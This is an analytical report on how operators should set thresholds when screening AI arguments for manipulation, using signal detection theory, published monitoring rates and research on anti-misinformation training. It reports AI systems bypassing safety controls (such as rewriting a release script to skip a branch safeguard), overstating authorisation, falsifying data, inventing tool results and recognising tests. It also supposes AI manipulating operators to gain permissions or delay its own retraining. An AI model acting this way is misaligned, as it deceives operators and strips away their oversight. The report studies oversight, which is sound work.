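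Coding agents are closer to the payments company's reviewer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, describes a replay of 54,218 past coding tasks by OpenAI's staff. The new model redid the final turn of each task, and an AI monitor graded the result. The monitor raised serious flags in 34 tasks (0.063%), for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It raised minor flags in 13.6%, for problems such as overstated confidence or overclaimed success.

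The lowest figure comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model. Anthropic's internal monitoring detected Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single model outputs). It detected no long-running strategic deception. Anthropic also reports a rate below 0.01% for similar behaviour by another model, Claude Opus 5.

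These rates differ by a factor of more than 1,000, mostly because the developers chose to count different things. The operator in the table would be right in about one rejection in 700 if the base rate were the rate of serious flags in OpenAI's replay, and in about one in four if it were the rate of minor flags. Any base rate for manipulation therefore depends on whether an AI system that says "all tests pass" without having run them is counted as manipulating its reader or just doing poor work.

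### Rates in tests built to provoke misbehaviour

There are also much higher figures, mostly from tests designed to make the model misbehave. OpenAI reports both kinds of result for Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flags in replayed everyday tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Minor flags in replayed everyday tasks | 19.5% | 13.6% |
| Misaligned outcomes in workplace tasks with deliberate traps | 18.8% | 3.4% |
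| Falsified data in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, ran the research task in the last row. The rate of falsification in that task is about 270 times the rate of serious flags in everyday work for Sol, but less than three times for Astra. No standard factor can convert a rate from such a test into the rate in ordinary use, because the ratio between the two differs a hundredfold between these successive models from the same company.

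Astra does better than Sol in every row, but provoking tests may not even rank models reliably. Williams and colleagues checked whether OpenAI's tests with deliberately difficult prompts had predicted if real rates of disallowed content would rise or fall from one model to the next. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the tests predicted the direction correctly in 7 of 13 cases, about as often as guessing would.

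The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed in its August 2026 *Incident Report* that AI agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs under deliberately permissive conditions. One agent submitted malicious code, which a human reviewer rejected.

Models can also often tell when someone is testing them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list this in the second International AI Safety Report as one reason safety testing before release has become harder. In Williams and colleagues' work, a detector built from GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of the traditional test runs as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or it may act carelessly because nothing seems to be at stake, so it isn't obvious which way this biases the results. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending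 on how much the model reasoned, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

### From published rates to a base rate

Lists of incidents are even less helpful for estimating frequency, because they have no denominator. In one serious case from OpenAI's replay, Astra rewrote a release script to make an exception to a safeguard that allowed releases only from a project's main branch. The incident alone doesn't show how often such cases occur; for that, readers also need to know that it was one of 34 cases in 54,218 tasks. Lists that depend on complaints have another gap, because the people affected may be the least likely to report a problem. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for harm.

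Many flags also do not concern arguments. In the release script example, Astra changed a file without persuading anyone. The studies also use different denominators, counting replies, conversations, coding tasks and completions. If a coding task took ten completions, a rate of 0.01% per completion would be about 0.1% per task.

Monitors make the same two errors as operators. If a monitor catches a share s of the real cases and wrongly flags a share f of the innocent ones, then

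share flagged = b × s + (1 − b) × f

When a behaviour is rare, false flags can far outnumber correct ones. Suppose the monitor in OpenAI's replay wrongly flagged one innocent task in 2,000. That would be an excellent error rate, but it would still account for about 27 of the 34 serious flags that OpenAI counted. The most severe level on OpenAI's scale, for behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan, has only ever been assigned by mistake or in artificial trials of the monitor. In Sharma and colleagues' study, the AI classifier came within one step of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but on a four-step scale, a classifier that meets this standard could still often confuse "moderate" with "severe".

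Monitors also miss cases, and probably not at random. Williams and colleagues point out that detecting deceptive or strategic behaviour often depends on the model's intent being visible in its reasoning. The count would therefore miss skilful manipulation that leaves no trace there, which is the kind operators have most reason to fear.

Even a perfect count would apply only to the conversations it came from. The ChatGPT figures exclude business accounts, OpenAI's Codex coding tool and access through programming interfaces, which many operators use. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for harm in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of conversations about software. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehaviour often changed more from week to week for one model than from that model to the next, although changes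 to the models' instructions may explain part of this.

What the AI system stands to gain may matter more than any of these factors. OpenAI and Anthropic both attribute most of the misbehaviour they caught to eagerness to finish the user's task. A system with aims of its own might argue honestly thousands of times and manipulate only when an operator's decision affected those aims. Those rare cases would barely change an average over everyday use. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A sample of one million conversations would have only about a one-in-ten chance of including one.

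Operators can learn almost nothing about the base rate from their own rejections. The operator in the first table rejects 31.0% of all arguments when the base rate is 0.1%, and 31.4% when it is 1%. To tell these two base rates apart with any confidence, the operator would have to judge roughly 67,000 arguments and know the false-alarm rate exactly. An operator who took each rejection as a confirmed case would believe that nearly a third of the system's arguments were manipulative. Thoroughly investigating a random sample of arguments would work better, but at a base rate of 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 would contain one manipulative argument on average, and none more than a third of the time.

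### The rate among warnings

The engineer at the payments company has received a warning, and manipulation may be more or less common among warnings than among all arguments. Suppose again that 100 of 10,000 arguments are manipulative, and that 5% of the honest ones, or 495, are warnings. If 2% of the manipulative arguments are warnings, then 2 of the 497 warnings are manipulative, or 0.4%. If 20% are warnings, the share is 20 of 515, or 3.9%. For the operator who rejects 70% of manipulative warnings and 31% of honest ones, the manipulative share of rejected warnings rises from about 0.9% to 8.4%, although 1% of all arguments are manipulative in both cases.

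The evidence on current systems leans towards the lower figure. Most of the deception that developers measure is false reassurance, such as claims that the work is finished, the tool ran or the answer is certain. A system that is too strongly biased towards completing its task has little reason to tell anyone to stop. If this pattern holds for code review, there is more reason to doubt an "all clear" than a warning to stop the release.

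One exception is a group of conversations, described by Sharma and colleagues, in which the assistant confirmed users' fears that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were watching them. This was also flattering agreement, but the users were already alarmed. An assistant could agree in the same way with an engineer who half expects a fault. The balance would also change for a system that had something to gain from a delay. Warnings against plans to retrain, replace or more closely monitor the system itself are a much smaller class than warnings in general, and none of the published rates covers them.

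### When a safer model arrives

In OpenAI's replay, Astra received 53% fewer serious flags than Sol. Suppose a company switches to a safer model and its base rate of manipulative arguments falls by the same proportion, from 1% to 0.47%, while its operator keeps the same threshold and is just as good at telling manipulative arguments from others. The hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same, but the numbers of hits and false alarms change.

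| Per 10,000 arguments | Older model | Safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative arguments rejected | 70 | 33 |
| Manipulative arguments accepted | 30 | 14 |
| Honest arguments rejected | 3,069 | 3,085 |
| Rejections that are right | 2.2% | 1.1% |

The company is safer, because 14 manipulative arguments get through instead of 30. But the screening now catches fewer than half as many manipulative arguments as before and rejects slightly more honest ones. It rejects 94 honest arguments for each manipulative one it catches, up from 44. The operator has no way of noticing this, since the overall rejection rate stays at about 31%. The calculation leaves out any effect of rarity on the operator's attention and any change in the AI system's behaviour in response to the screening.

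The rate does not always fall with newer models. Replies in which ChatGPT misstated or invented tool results rose from 65 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 207 per 100,000 with GPT-5.4. An operator who screened both models with the same threshold, and detected these replies equally well in both, would have accepted about three times as many after the upgrade.

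## What each error costs, and where the threshold should sit

At a base rate of 1%, the operator in the calculations above rejects 44 honest arguments for every manipulative one. This may still be the best result available. If accepting one manipulative argument does as much damage as rejecting a hundred honest ones, each hit prevents more damage than the 44 false alarms cause.

### Deriving the best threshold

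Suppose an operator has read an argument and puts the probability that it is manipulative at q. Accepting it costs, on average, q times the cost of a miss. Rejecting it costs (1 − q) times the cost of a false alarm. Rejecting is cheaper when

q / (1 − q) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

which is the same as saying that q exceeds

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

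*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses this fraction to decide which computer-security alerts analysts should look at. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the fraction is 1/101, and the operator should reject any argument with more than about a 1% chance of being manipulative. Most of the arguments a well-calibrated operator rejects will then be honest.

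The cost of a false alarm is how much worse things turn out when the operator rejects an honest argument instead of accepting it, and the cost of a miss is how much worse they turn out when the operator accepts a manipulative argument instead of rejecting it. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, give the general formula, which adds the benefit of each correct decision to the cost of the matching mistake. These costs can be smaller than they look. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, point out that if a disease has no effective treatment, failing to diagnose it may be little worse than diagnosing it. Similarly, if a manipulative message warns of a real double charge, rejecting it leaves customers paying twice, and accepting it might even be better.

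The next step brings in the base rate, p. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an argument is manipulative are the base-rate odds, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the height of the manipulative bell curve divided by the height of the honest one at the point where the argument falls on the scale. Putting this into the inequality above, the operator should reject when

likelihood ratio > [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

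This rule has been part of signal detection theory from the start. Lynn and Barrett (2014) note in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory* that Tanner and Swets's 1954 paper and Green and Swets's 1966 book both included costs and benefits.

Call the right-hand side R. To turn R into a position on the scale, put the average of the honest arguments at 0 and the average of the manipulative ones at d′, and give both curves a standard deviation of 1. The likelihood ratio at a point x is then e raised to the power d′x − d′²/2. Setting this equal to R, taking logarithms and solving for x gives the best cut-off, k:

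k = ln(R) / d′ + d′ / 2

The second term is the midpoint between the curves, and the first is the threshold's distance from it, which is the bias measure c. When R is 1, the best threshold is at the midpoint.

Landy observes that the base rate and the costs have additive effects on k, since the logarithm of a product is a sum. Rare manipulation raises the threshold, and costly misses lower it. Airport baggage screeners face the same conflict, because bombs are extremely rare and missing one is a disaster. When targets are that rare, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Swets and colleagues cite an estimate for a machine that would have found 95% of plastic explosives in luggage and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless bags. In ordinary use, it would have produced 5 million false alarms for each real bomb.

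### A thousand arguments

Suppose 1,000 arguments reach an operator and ten of them are manipulative. A false alarm wastes an hour of an engineer's time, and a miss wastes 100 hours. The operator's d′ is 1. Then

R = (0.99 / 0.01) × (1 / 100) = 0.99

k = ln(0.99) / 1 + 1 / 2 ≈ 0.49

Because manipulation is rare, the operator should reject fewer arguments, but the harm from a miss is a reason to reject more. These two effects almost cancel out, so the best threshold is very close to the midpoint. At that threshold, the operator misses about 3 of the 10 manipulative arguments and rejects 309 honest ones, for a total loss of about 614 hours.

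| Policy | Best k | Misses | False alarms | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | – | 10 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Reject everything | – | 0 | 990 | 990 |
| Screen with d′ = 0.2 | 0.05 | 4.4 | 475 | 916 |
| Screen with d′ = 1 | 0.49 | 3.1 | 309 | 614 |
| Screen with d′ = 2 | 0.99 | 1.6 | 158 | 316 |

(The losses come from unrounded numbers of errors.)

People achieved a d′ of about 0.2 in the AI debates, in lie detection and against the concealed sales pitch. At that level, screening saves only 74 hours compared with rejecting everything. The operator accepts 515 honest arguments, which saves 515 hours, but also lets through 4.4 manipulative ones, which loses 440. When the two kinds of argument look almost alike, an operator can't accept many honest ones without accepting nearly the same share of manipulative ones.

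Small errors in placing the threshold matter less. At a d′ of 1, setting the threshold one standard deviation too high or too low raises the loss from 614 to about 755, still well below the loss from accepting or rejecting everything.

Accuracy is a misleading target here. An operator who accepts everything is right 99% of the time and loses 1,000 hours, while one with the best threshold is right only 69% of the time but loses 614 hours. Lynn and Barrett show the same conflict in simulations, and cite evidence that people adjust their thresholds more easily to base rates than to the losses from errors. If operators do the same and just try to be right as often as possible, they will accept too much when manipulation is rare and misses cause large losses.

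### Where screening stops paying

The example favours screening, because accepting everything and rejecting everything happen to cost almost the same. In general, accepting everything costs p times the cost of a miss per argument, and rejecting everything costs (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. They break even when

cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm = (1 − p) / p

At a base rate of 1%, the break-even ratio is 99, so accepting everything beats rejecting everything only if a miss is less than 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The next table uses the same 1,000 arguments and changes only how bad a miss is. The last three columns show the loss at the best threshold for each d′.

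| Cost of a miss | Accept everything | Reject everything | d′ = 0.2 | d′ = 1 | d′ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 990 | 100 | 99 | 72 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 990 | 916 | 614 | 316 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 990 | 990 | 980 | 712 |

With a d′ of 1, screening cuts the expected cost of errors by 38% compared with the better blanket policy when the cost ratio is 100, but by only about 1% when the ratio is 10 or 1,000. With a d′ of 0.2, screening has no benefit at a ratio of 10 or 1,000, because the best threshold k is more than 11 standard deviations from the honest average. An operator this poor at telling manipulative arguments from honest ones should usually ignore how manipulative they look and follow whichever blanket policy has the lower expected cost.

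Lynn and Barrett say that, in general, the less well people can tell two things apart, the more extreme their bias should be. They compare this to crossing a cluttered room in the dark, where it makes sense to slow down even though there are no more obstacles than in the light. In an experiment on recognising anger, people who discriminated poorly tended to have more extreme thresholds, and those whose thresholds were closer to the best one earned more points.

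The direction of the bias depends on R, however. Someone who learns that they are bad at spotting manipulation should become more suspicious only if R is below 1. If manipulation is so rare, or false alarms so harmful, that R is above 1, they should accept more.

Operators therefore need at least a rough idea of the base rate, but published rates for related behaviours differ by a factor of more than 1,000. Kaivanto and Steel illustrate the problem with a tuberculosis test that has a d′ of 1. They hold the cost ratio at 1 to 400, based on a survey of physicians' judgements, and change only how common the disease is. At a prevalence of 0.05%, the best threshold flags 14% of people with tuberculosis and 1.6% of people without it. At 0.87%, the figure for Lusaka province in Zambia, the best threshold flags 96% of people with the disease and 78% of people without it.

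Anyone who can't estimate the base rate or how bad each error is can still work backwards from a threshold to the ratio of harms it implies, as Kaivanto and Steel also propose. Suppose an operator with a d′ of 1 insists on rejecting 90% of manipulative arguments, and so rejects 61% of honest ones. At a base rate of 1%, this threshold makes sense only if a miss is about 216 times as bad as a false alarm. At 0.1%, the ratio rises to about 2,180. The operator may never have considered these ratios, but a manager can ask whether anyone believes them. In a medical example from Swets and colleagues, a radiologist orders further tests when the probability of breast cancer exceeds 5%. This implies that missing a cancer is 19 times as bad as a needless follow-up, and lowering the limit to 2% raises the ratio to 49.

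### Why one threshold cannot serve every argument

So far every false alarm has wasted one hour. That might be right for an AI system's suggestion about tidying up some code, but rejecting an honest warning about a double charge could do far more harm. Suppose that wrongly rejecting a warning does, on average, a tenth as much harm as a miss, instead of a hundredth. This would be true if one honest warning in ten were correct, ignoring a correct warning did as much harm as accepting a manipulative one, and rejecting the other nine did no harm.

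With the same base rate and a d′ of 1, R rises to 9.9 and k to about 2.8. The operator should now reject only 4% of manipulative warnings and 0.3% of honest ones, which is close to accepting them all. If the operator kept the old threshold of 0.49, then for every 1,000 warnings, 305 hours would be lost to three misses and 3,090 to 309 false alarms, a total of about 3,395. Accepting every warning would lose 1,000 hours. A threshold that suits AI arguments in general can therefore do more than three times as much harm as no screening when operators apply it to warnings.

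Better discrimination makes screening warnings worthwhile again. With a d′ of 2, the best threshold k is about 2.15, and the operator catches 44% of manipulative warnings while rejecting 1.6% of honest ones.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the operator does instead. An engineer who rejects the warning falls back on the existing view that the release is ready. If the engineer would have found the fault anyway, little is lost. Similarly, the model in *Beyond AI advice* shows that following more advice improves results when the AI system is more accurate than the person, but can make them worse when the person is more accurate. Wrongful rejections therefore do more harm as AI systems become more accurate than the people who review them, at least when the systems are honest.

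Institutions often keep one threshold for very different decisions. Swets (1992), in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, complained that people in many important fields did not appreciate even the idea of adjusting a threshold to the situation. For example, according to Swets and colleagues, manufacturers chose the cut-offs for HIV tests when laboratories used them to screen donated blood, where a false alarm wastes a pint of blood. The cut-offs stayed the same when doctors began to use the tests on patients, and across groups whose estimated infection rates ranged from 30 to 45,000 per 100,000 people. If the costs were constant, that range alone would move the best R from over 3,000 to about 1.

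Drug approval shows that a uniform rule can be much too strict for one disease and somewhat too lax for another. A standard clinical trial gives an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, used American data on the burden of each disease to calculate the chance that would minimise the expected harm to patients. For pancreatic cancer it was 27.9%, because patients with so little time lose much more from missing an effective drug than from trying a useless one. For prostate cancer it was 1.2%.

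Leaving each operator to choose a threshold is no solution, because operators whose employer never states the costs of the two errors will probably choose very different ones. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens, some of them cracked, to 17 bases and had more than 100 technicians inspect them with each of two imaging methods. Swets and colleagues report that the technicians' false-alarm rates ran from zero to almost 100%. Nobody controlled their thresholds, so the same specimen might pass with one technician and fail with another.

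The drawback of separate thresholds is that someone has to classify each message, and a manipulative message worded as an urgent warning can get less strict screening. Sorting messages by the action they request is safer than sorting them by the danger they describe, because the operator can see the requested action.

### When either error may be irreversible

The usual argument for a low suspicion threshold is that a successful manipulation may be impossible to undo. An AI system that persuades someone to grant it permissions might use those permissions to stop anyone from revoking them. A wrongful rejection seems easier to repair, because the operator can reconsider the message the next day.

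Sometimes a rejected warning can't be reconsidered in time. During the space shuttle Columbia's last flight in 2003, engineers worried that foam that struck the wing at launch had damaged it, and they requested satellite images. NASA managers turned them down, and the shuttle broke up on re-entry. These warnings came from people and nobody suspected manipulation, but rejecting an honest AI warning could be just as irreversible. Irreversibility makes whichever error causes it worse, so it doesn't by itself favour a low or a high threshold.

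The formula can help set a threshold only if the harm from each kind of error is finite, and someone has to estimate that harm. A stronger version of the argument is that some manipulations would be so catastrophic that no number of false alarms could outweigh them. If a miss is infinitely bad, R is zero and the operator must reject everything, so there is no point in reading the system's arguments. By the same reasoning, if ignoring a warning could be infinitely bad, the operator must accept every warning, and anyone who accepts both premises can't use the formula to choose between them.

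The best guide to the size of each loss is the action the operator is asked to approve. Suppose the AI system asks the payments company to postpone a release by one day. If the message is manipulative and there is no fault, accepting it wastes a day. Suppose also that a third of honest warnings are correct, and that a double charge takes 30 days of work to put right. Rejecting an honest warning then loses nine days on average, which is ten days of repair work minus the day saved by not postponing. The operator should therefore agree to the delay unless the chance of manipulation is above 90%. With a base rate of 1% and a d′ of 1, the best threshold k is about 7.3, which almost no message would reach.

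Suppose the system asks for standing permission to change the live payment software so that it can repair faults faster. Rejecting an honest request means a day of slower repairs, while granting a manipulative one might do as much harm as 10,000 such days. The best k is about −4.1, so the operator should refuse almost every such request, however honest it looks. A rule against granting this permission on the basis of an argument would work just as well and be easier to follow.

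In both cases the stakes determine the decision, and an operator with a d′ of 1 gains nothing by judging the tone of the message. This is a serious objection to training that lowers the threshold for every message. Such training makes operators more likely to refuse the one-day delay, where suspicion does harm, and adds little protection against the request for permissions, where a rule would already provide it.

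However, the line between cautious steps and requests for power is not always clear. "Switch off the monitor, because it is corrupting the logs" sounds cautious but removes a safeguard. A warning that urges the operator to roll back a security update or postpone retraining the AI system itself might do the same. Harmless delays can also add up. A system that got every release postponed would do much more damage than one postponement suggests, so the operator has to estimate the harm from a policy of agreeing as well as from the single decision.

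Refusing a request for power can also do serious harm. If an attacker is emptying customers' accounts and an AI system asks to disconnect a server, disconnecting it may be the only thing that would help. Both errors could be disastrous in this case, and the best threshold might lie anywhere. The operator can often reduce the harm from a miss and keep most of the benefit by granting a narrower request, such as letting the system disconnect one server for an hour. Similarly, if a message combines a real warning with a request for permissions, the engineer can stop the release and still refuse the permissions.

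When a cautious step has little downside, it may also be worth taking under uncertainty. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* includes such a rule, which passes highly uncertain alerts to an analyst even if they fall slightly below the threshold. An operator may also be able to check the claim before deciding.

### Who pays for each error

The calculations above count every cost, whoever bears it, but an individual operator may count only their own. An engineer who accepts a manipulative message will probably be named in the incident report. If the engineer rejects an honest warning, customers pay twice, support staff deal with the complaints, and the report may list the bug as the cause.

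Suppose the engineer bears all of the loss from a miss but only a fifth of the loss from a false alarm. In the running example, the threshold that minimizes the engineer's own loss is about −1.12, well below the 0.49 that minimizes the total loss. At the lower threshold, the engineer rejects 98% of manipulative arguments and 87% of honest ones. The engineer's own loss falls from 367 to 189, but the total loss rises from 614 to 877, even if nobody is careless or confused.

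Employers can strengthen the effect by looking down on people who rely on AI. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker who can keep a first answer or switch to an AI recommendation, and whose evaluator marks down visible reliance on AI. The worker should then ignore some recommendations that would have improved the answer's accuracy, because the penalty outweighs the gain. An engineer who cites an AI warning as the reason for halting a release may face the same penalty, even when the warning is right.

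Critics make a similar argument about government agencies. Econlib's *Asymmetric Accountability*, an opinion piece, claims that agencies guard too much against visible errors that can end a career, and too little against errors whose harm is spread out and no one's fault in particular. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, from an advocacy site critical of the FDA, applies this to medicines. It argues that people harmed by a bad drug can be identified, and their cases lead the FDA to correct its mistake, but people who die for want of a drug the FDA refused usually never learn that it would have saved them.

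The comparison fits lost warnings fairly well. A rejected warning leaves no trace unless someone keeps it, and when the fault appears, nobody may remember that the AI system described it weeks earlier. The comparison fits manipulation less well, because a skilful manipulator tries to leave the operator unaware that anything went wrong. Misses are easier to see than false alarms once they are discovered, but some never are, so an institution that learns only from known incidents could underestimate both errors.

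Institutions are not always too cautious. Montazerhodjat and Lo found the usual approval rule too lax for prostate cancer. An ignored warning also becomes very visible when it ends in catastrophe, as it did after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, which led to a presidential commission. In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, Heimann (1993) proposed a theory of organisational reliability that covers both kinds of error, and applied it to NASA before and after the accident. The errors most likely to escape notice are wrongly rejected warnings of moderate harm, such as a warning about a fault that overcharges a few hundred customers.

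Swets and colleagues report that buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high hit rate without mentioning the false-alarm rate, and that manufacturers went along with this. Officials were left asking whether pilots would still respond quickly if only one alarm in 20 was real. A company makes the same omission if it sets its operators a target for catching manipulation but no limit on how many honest arguments they reject.

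## What anti-manipulation training does to the threshold

A company that wants its staff to catch more manipulation will probably start with a course. It might teach them not to trust the system, as Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues propose, or to recognize the techniques that manipulators use. Nobody seems to have measured how either kind of course affects people who operate frontier AI systems. The closest evidence comes from training against false news, warnings about AI-generated content, an experiment with an AI classifier, and phishing exercises at work. Most of it tests how well people judge whether claims are true, not whether arguments are honest.

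### Teaching the techniques in advance

Most of this research is about psychological inoculation, in which people see weakened examples of misleading arguments so that they will resist stronger ones later. The best-known version is *Bad News*, a free browser game that takes about 15 minutes. The player spreads fake news and tries to gain followers without losing credibility, using six techniques: impersonation, emotional language, polarisation, conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. More than a million people have played it. *Go Viral!*, a five-minute game about COVID-19, covers three techniques.

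In a typical experiment, people rate headlines or social media posts, play the game and then rate the posts again. Belief in the false posts falls, and the developers took this as evidence that the game helps people spot misinformation. But players who had only become more suspicious would also believe fewer false posts. Some early papers left the ratings of true posts out of the main analysis or did not report them.

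In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalyzed five studies of the two games by drawing ROC curves from the ratings. Discrimination improved by 0.17 standard deviations of people's scores among players and by 0.09 in the comparison groups, which played Tetris or no game. That difference could easily be due to chance. The tendency to call posts false rose by 0.57 standard deviations among players and 0.16 in the comparison groups, a statistically significant difference. The games therefore mostly produced what this report calls blanket distrust.

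*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports new data from four teams of psychology students, who each repeated one of the original experiments, with 353 participants in total. They used eight true posts instead of the original three. After the game, belief in false posts fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in true posts by 0.51. The data favoured the hypothesis of no difference in discrimination between the game and Tetris by about eight to one.

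An earlier study in India, with 1,002 participants, found that discrimination improved by 0.45 standard deviations after the game. However, everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, ran a preregistered version with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for half of them. The average area under the ROC curve was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. Participants' tendency to call headlines false did not reliably change either, so the game does not always make people more suspicious. The sample was large enough to detect a gain of about 0.30, but could have missed a much smaller one.

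### Two larger analyses

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reached the opposite conclusion. They reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that games and videos improved discrimination without making people more inclined to call everything false. One of the researchers, Sander van der Linden, helped develop *Bad News*.

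The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, writes that this result moved him back towards thinking that inoculation works. His main reservation is that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If the group tended to pick false items with obvious and unrealistic signs of falsehood, people could learn to spot those signs without getting better at judging ordinary news. Adding more experiments with the same flaw would not remove it.

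A third analysis, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, is a network meta-analysis of 30 experiments with 30,530 people. This method compares several treatments at once by linking experiments that share a comparison group. The table gives its main results for five kinds of intervention, in standard deviations on the evidence scale, with 95% intervals in brackets.

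| Intervention | People who received it | Change in d′ | Shift towards calling items false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation | 729 | 0.00 (−0.13 to 0.14) | 0.10 (0.01 to 0.21) |
| Media literacy training | 5,015 | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.16) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.16) |
| Reminders to think about accuracy | 1,150 | 0.04 (−0.10 to 0.20) | 0.00 (−0.09 to 0.09) |
| Feedback | 57 | 0.15 (−0.21 to 0.51) | 0.21 (−0.09 to 0.53) |
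| Payment for correct answers | 1,246 | 0.20 (0.09 to 0.31) | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.05) |

Only payment clearly improved discrimination. This suggests that some errors come from a lack of effort rather than a lack of skill. Professional operators may already be trying hard, in which case paying them for accuracy would help less.

Even a shift of 0.10 matters when manipulation is rare. Suppose an operator with a d′ of 1 and a threshold at the midpoint receives 10,000 arguments, of which 100 are manipulative. If a course lowers the threshold by 0.10 and changes nothing else, the operator will catch three or four more manipulative arguments and reject about 360 more honest ones.

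### Why the analyses disagree

The analyses cover different experiments. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham looked at two games, Simchon and colleagues added videos, and the network meta-analysis mostly covers other kinds of training. Only 729 of the 19,260 people in its main analysis had received inoculation, so its estimate of zero is compatible with a small gain or a small loss. The same is true of the earlier reanalysis, whose figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.22 to 0.38 for the games' effect on discrimination, compared with the control activities. Simchon and colleagues had far more data, so they could detect an effect that the other two analyses would miss. A small real improvement would fit all three analyses, but their findings on added suspicion would still conflict.

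The choice of test items can also create an apparent improvement. The largest study of *Bad News*, with 13,564 players in the reanalysis, used two true headlines that had been widely reported and three false ones invented by the researchers. Players already rated the true headlines near the top of the scale, and hardly any had reason to change their minds about well-known events. Players were less sure about the invented headlines, so extra suspicion affected those ratings much more. The area under the ROC curve rose from 0.88 to 0.91, but Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute the rise to the choice of headlines. A course for operators could appear to work for the same reason if the honest warnings in its final test described famous incidents.

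Items can differ in difficulty even when none is famous. A week after one experiment with *Go Viral!*, both the people who had played it and those who had played Tetris discriminated better on a new set of posts than they had before. The new posts were probably easier. Without the Tetris group, the improvement would have looked like an effect of *Go Viral!*.

Another source of disagreement is how researchers measure success. Many treat a wider gap between the average ratings of true and false items as better discernment, but that gap, like overall accuracy, can change when only the threshold moves. If an operator with a d′ of 2 lowers the threshold from 2.0 to 1.0, the gap between the shares of manipulative and honest arguments rejected widens from 48 to 68 percentage points.

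Much of the literature doesn't allow even this comparison. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 studies covering 42,530 people. Thirty-one of the studies reported how credible people found misinformation, but only 12 reported how well they told it apart from real information. A later meta-analysis of 40 studies, *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, looks only at reactions to misleading content, so it can't separate better discrimination from blanket distrust.

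Results also depend on how the ratings are analysed. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used every point on the rating scale. The network meta-analysis converted ratings into "true" or "false", treated answers at the exact midpoint as missing, and excluded the participants who had given them. It lost 28% of its data overall. If training makes people less certain, some will choose the midpoint more often, and an analysis that drops them will miss part of the effect. Simchon and colleagues used a hierarchical model, which estimates individual people and whole experiments together. This gets more information from short tests but can't correct for unrepresentative items.

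Pfänder and Altay, who were preparing another signal-detection analysis, wrote in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (June 2025) that it was not yet clear whether interventions against misinformation improve discrimination or only make people more sceptical. For inoculation, the most reasonable reading is that any gain in discrimination is small and depends on the items tested, while added suspicion is common but not inevitable. A company should not assume that people who take an inoculation course will trust honest warnings as much as they did before.

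### When the bias changes but the cut-off does not

This report has so far treated a stronger tendency to call things false as a lower threshold. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham warn that this may be wrong. The bias measure, c, gives the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the two bell curves' averages, so it falls if the threshold goes down, but also if both averages go up while the threshold stays where it is.

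Suppose the honest arguments an engineer sees average 0 on the scale of apparent manipulativeness, the manipulative ones average 1, and the cut-off is 0.5. A course could make the engineer less tolerant, lowering the cut-off to 0.2. Or it could teach that urgency is a sign of manipulation. Urgent messages of both kinds would then look more manipulative, and both averages might rise by 0.3 while the cut-off stayed at 0.5. In either case the engineer would reject 79% of manipulative arguments and 42% of honest ones, up from 69% and 31%. Someone with only a record of the engineer's decisions could not tell which change had occurred.

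The number of lost warnings is the same either way, but the remedy may differ. An engineer who has become less tolerant might relax after learning how rare manipulation is or how much harm a false alarm does. If the engineer has instead learned to see urgency as a bad sign, more messages seem manipulative by the same standard as before, and the engineer needs examples of urgent messages that were honest.

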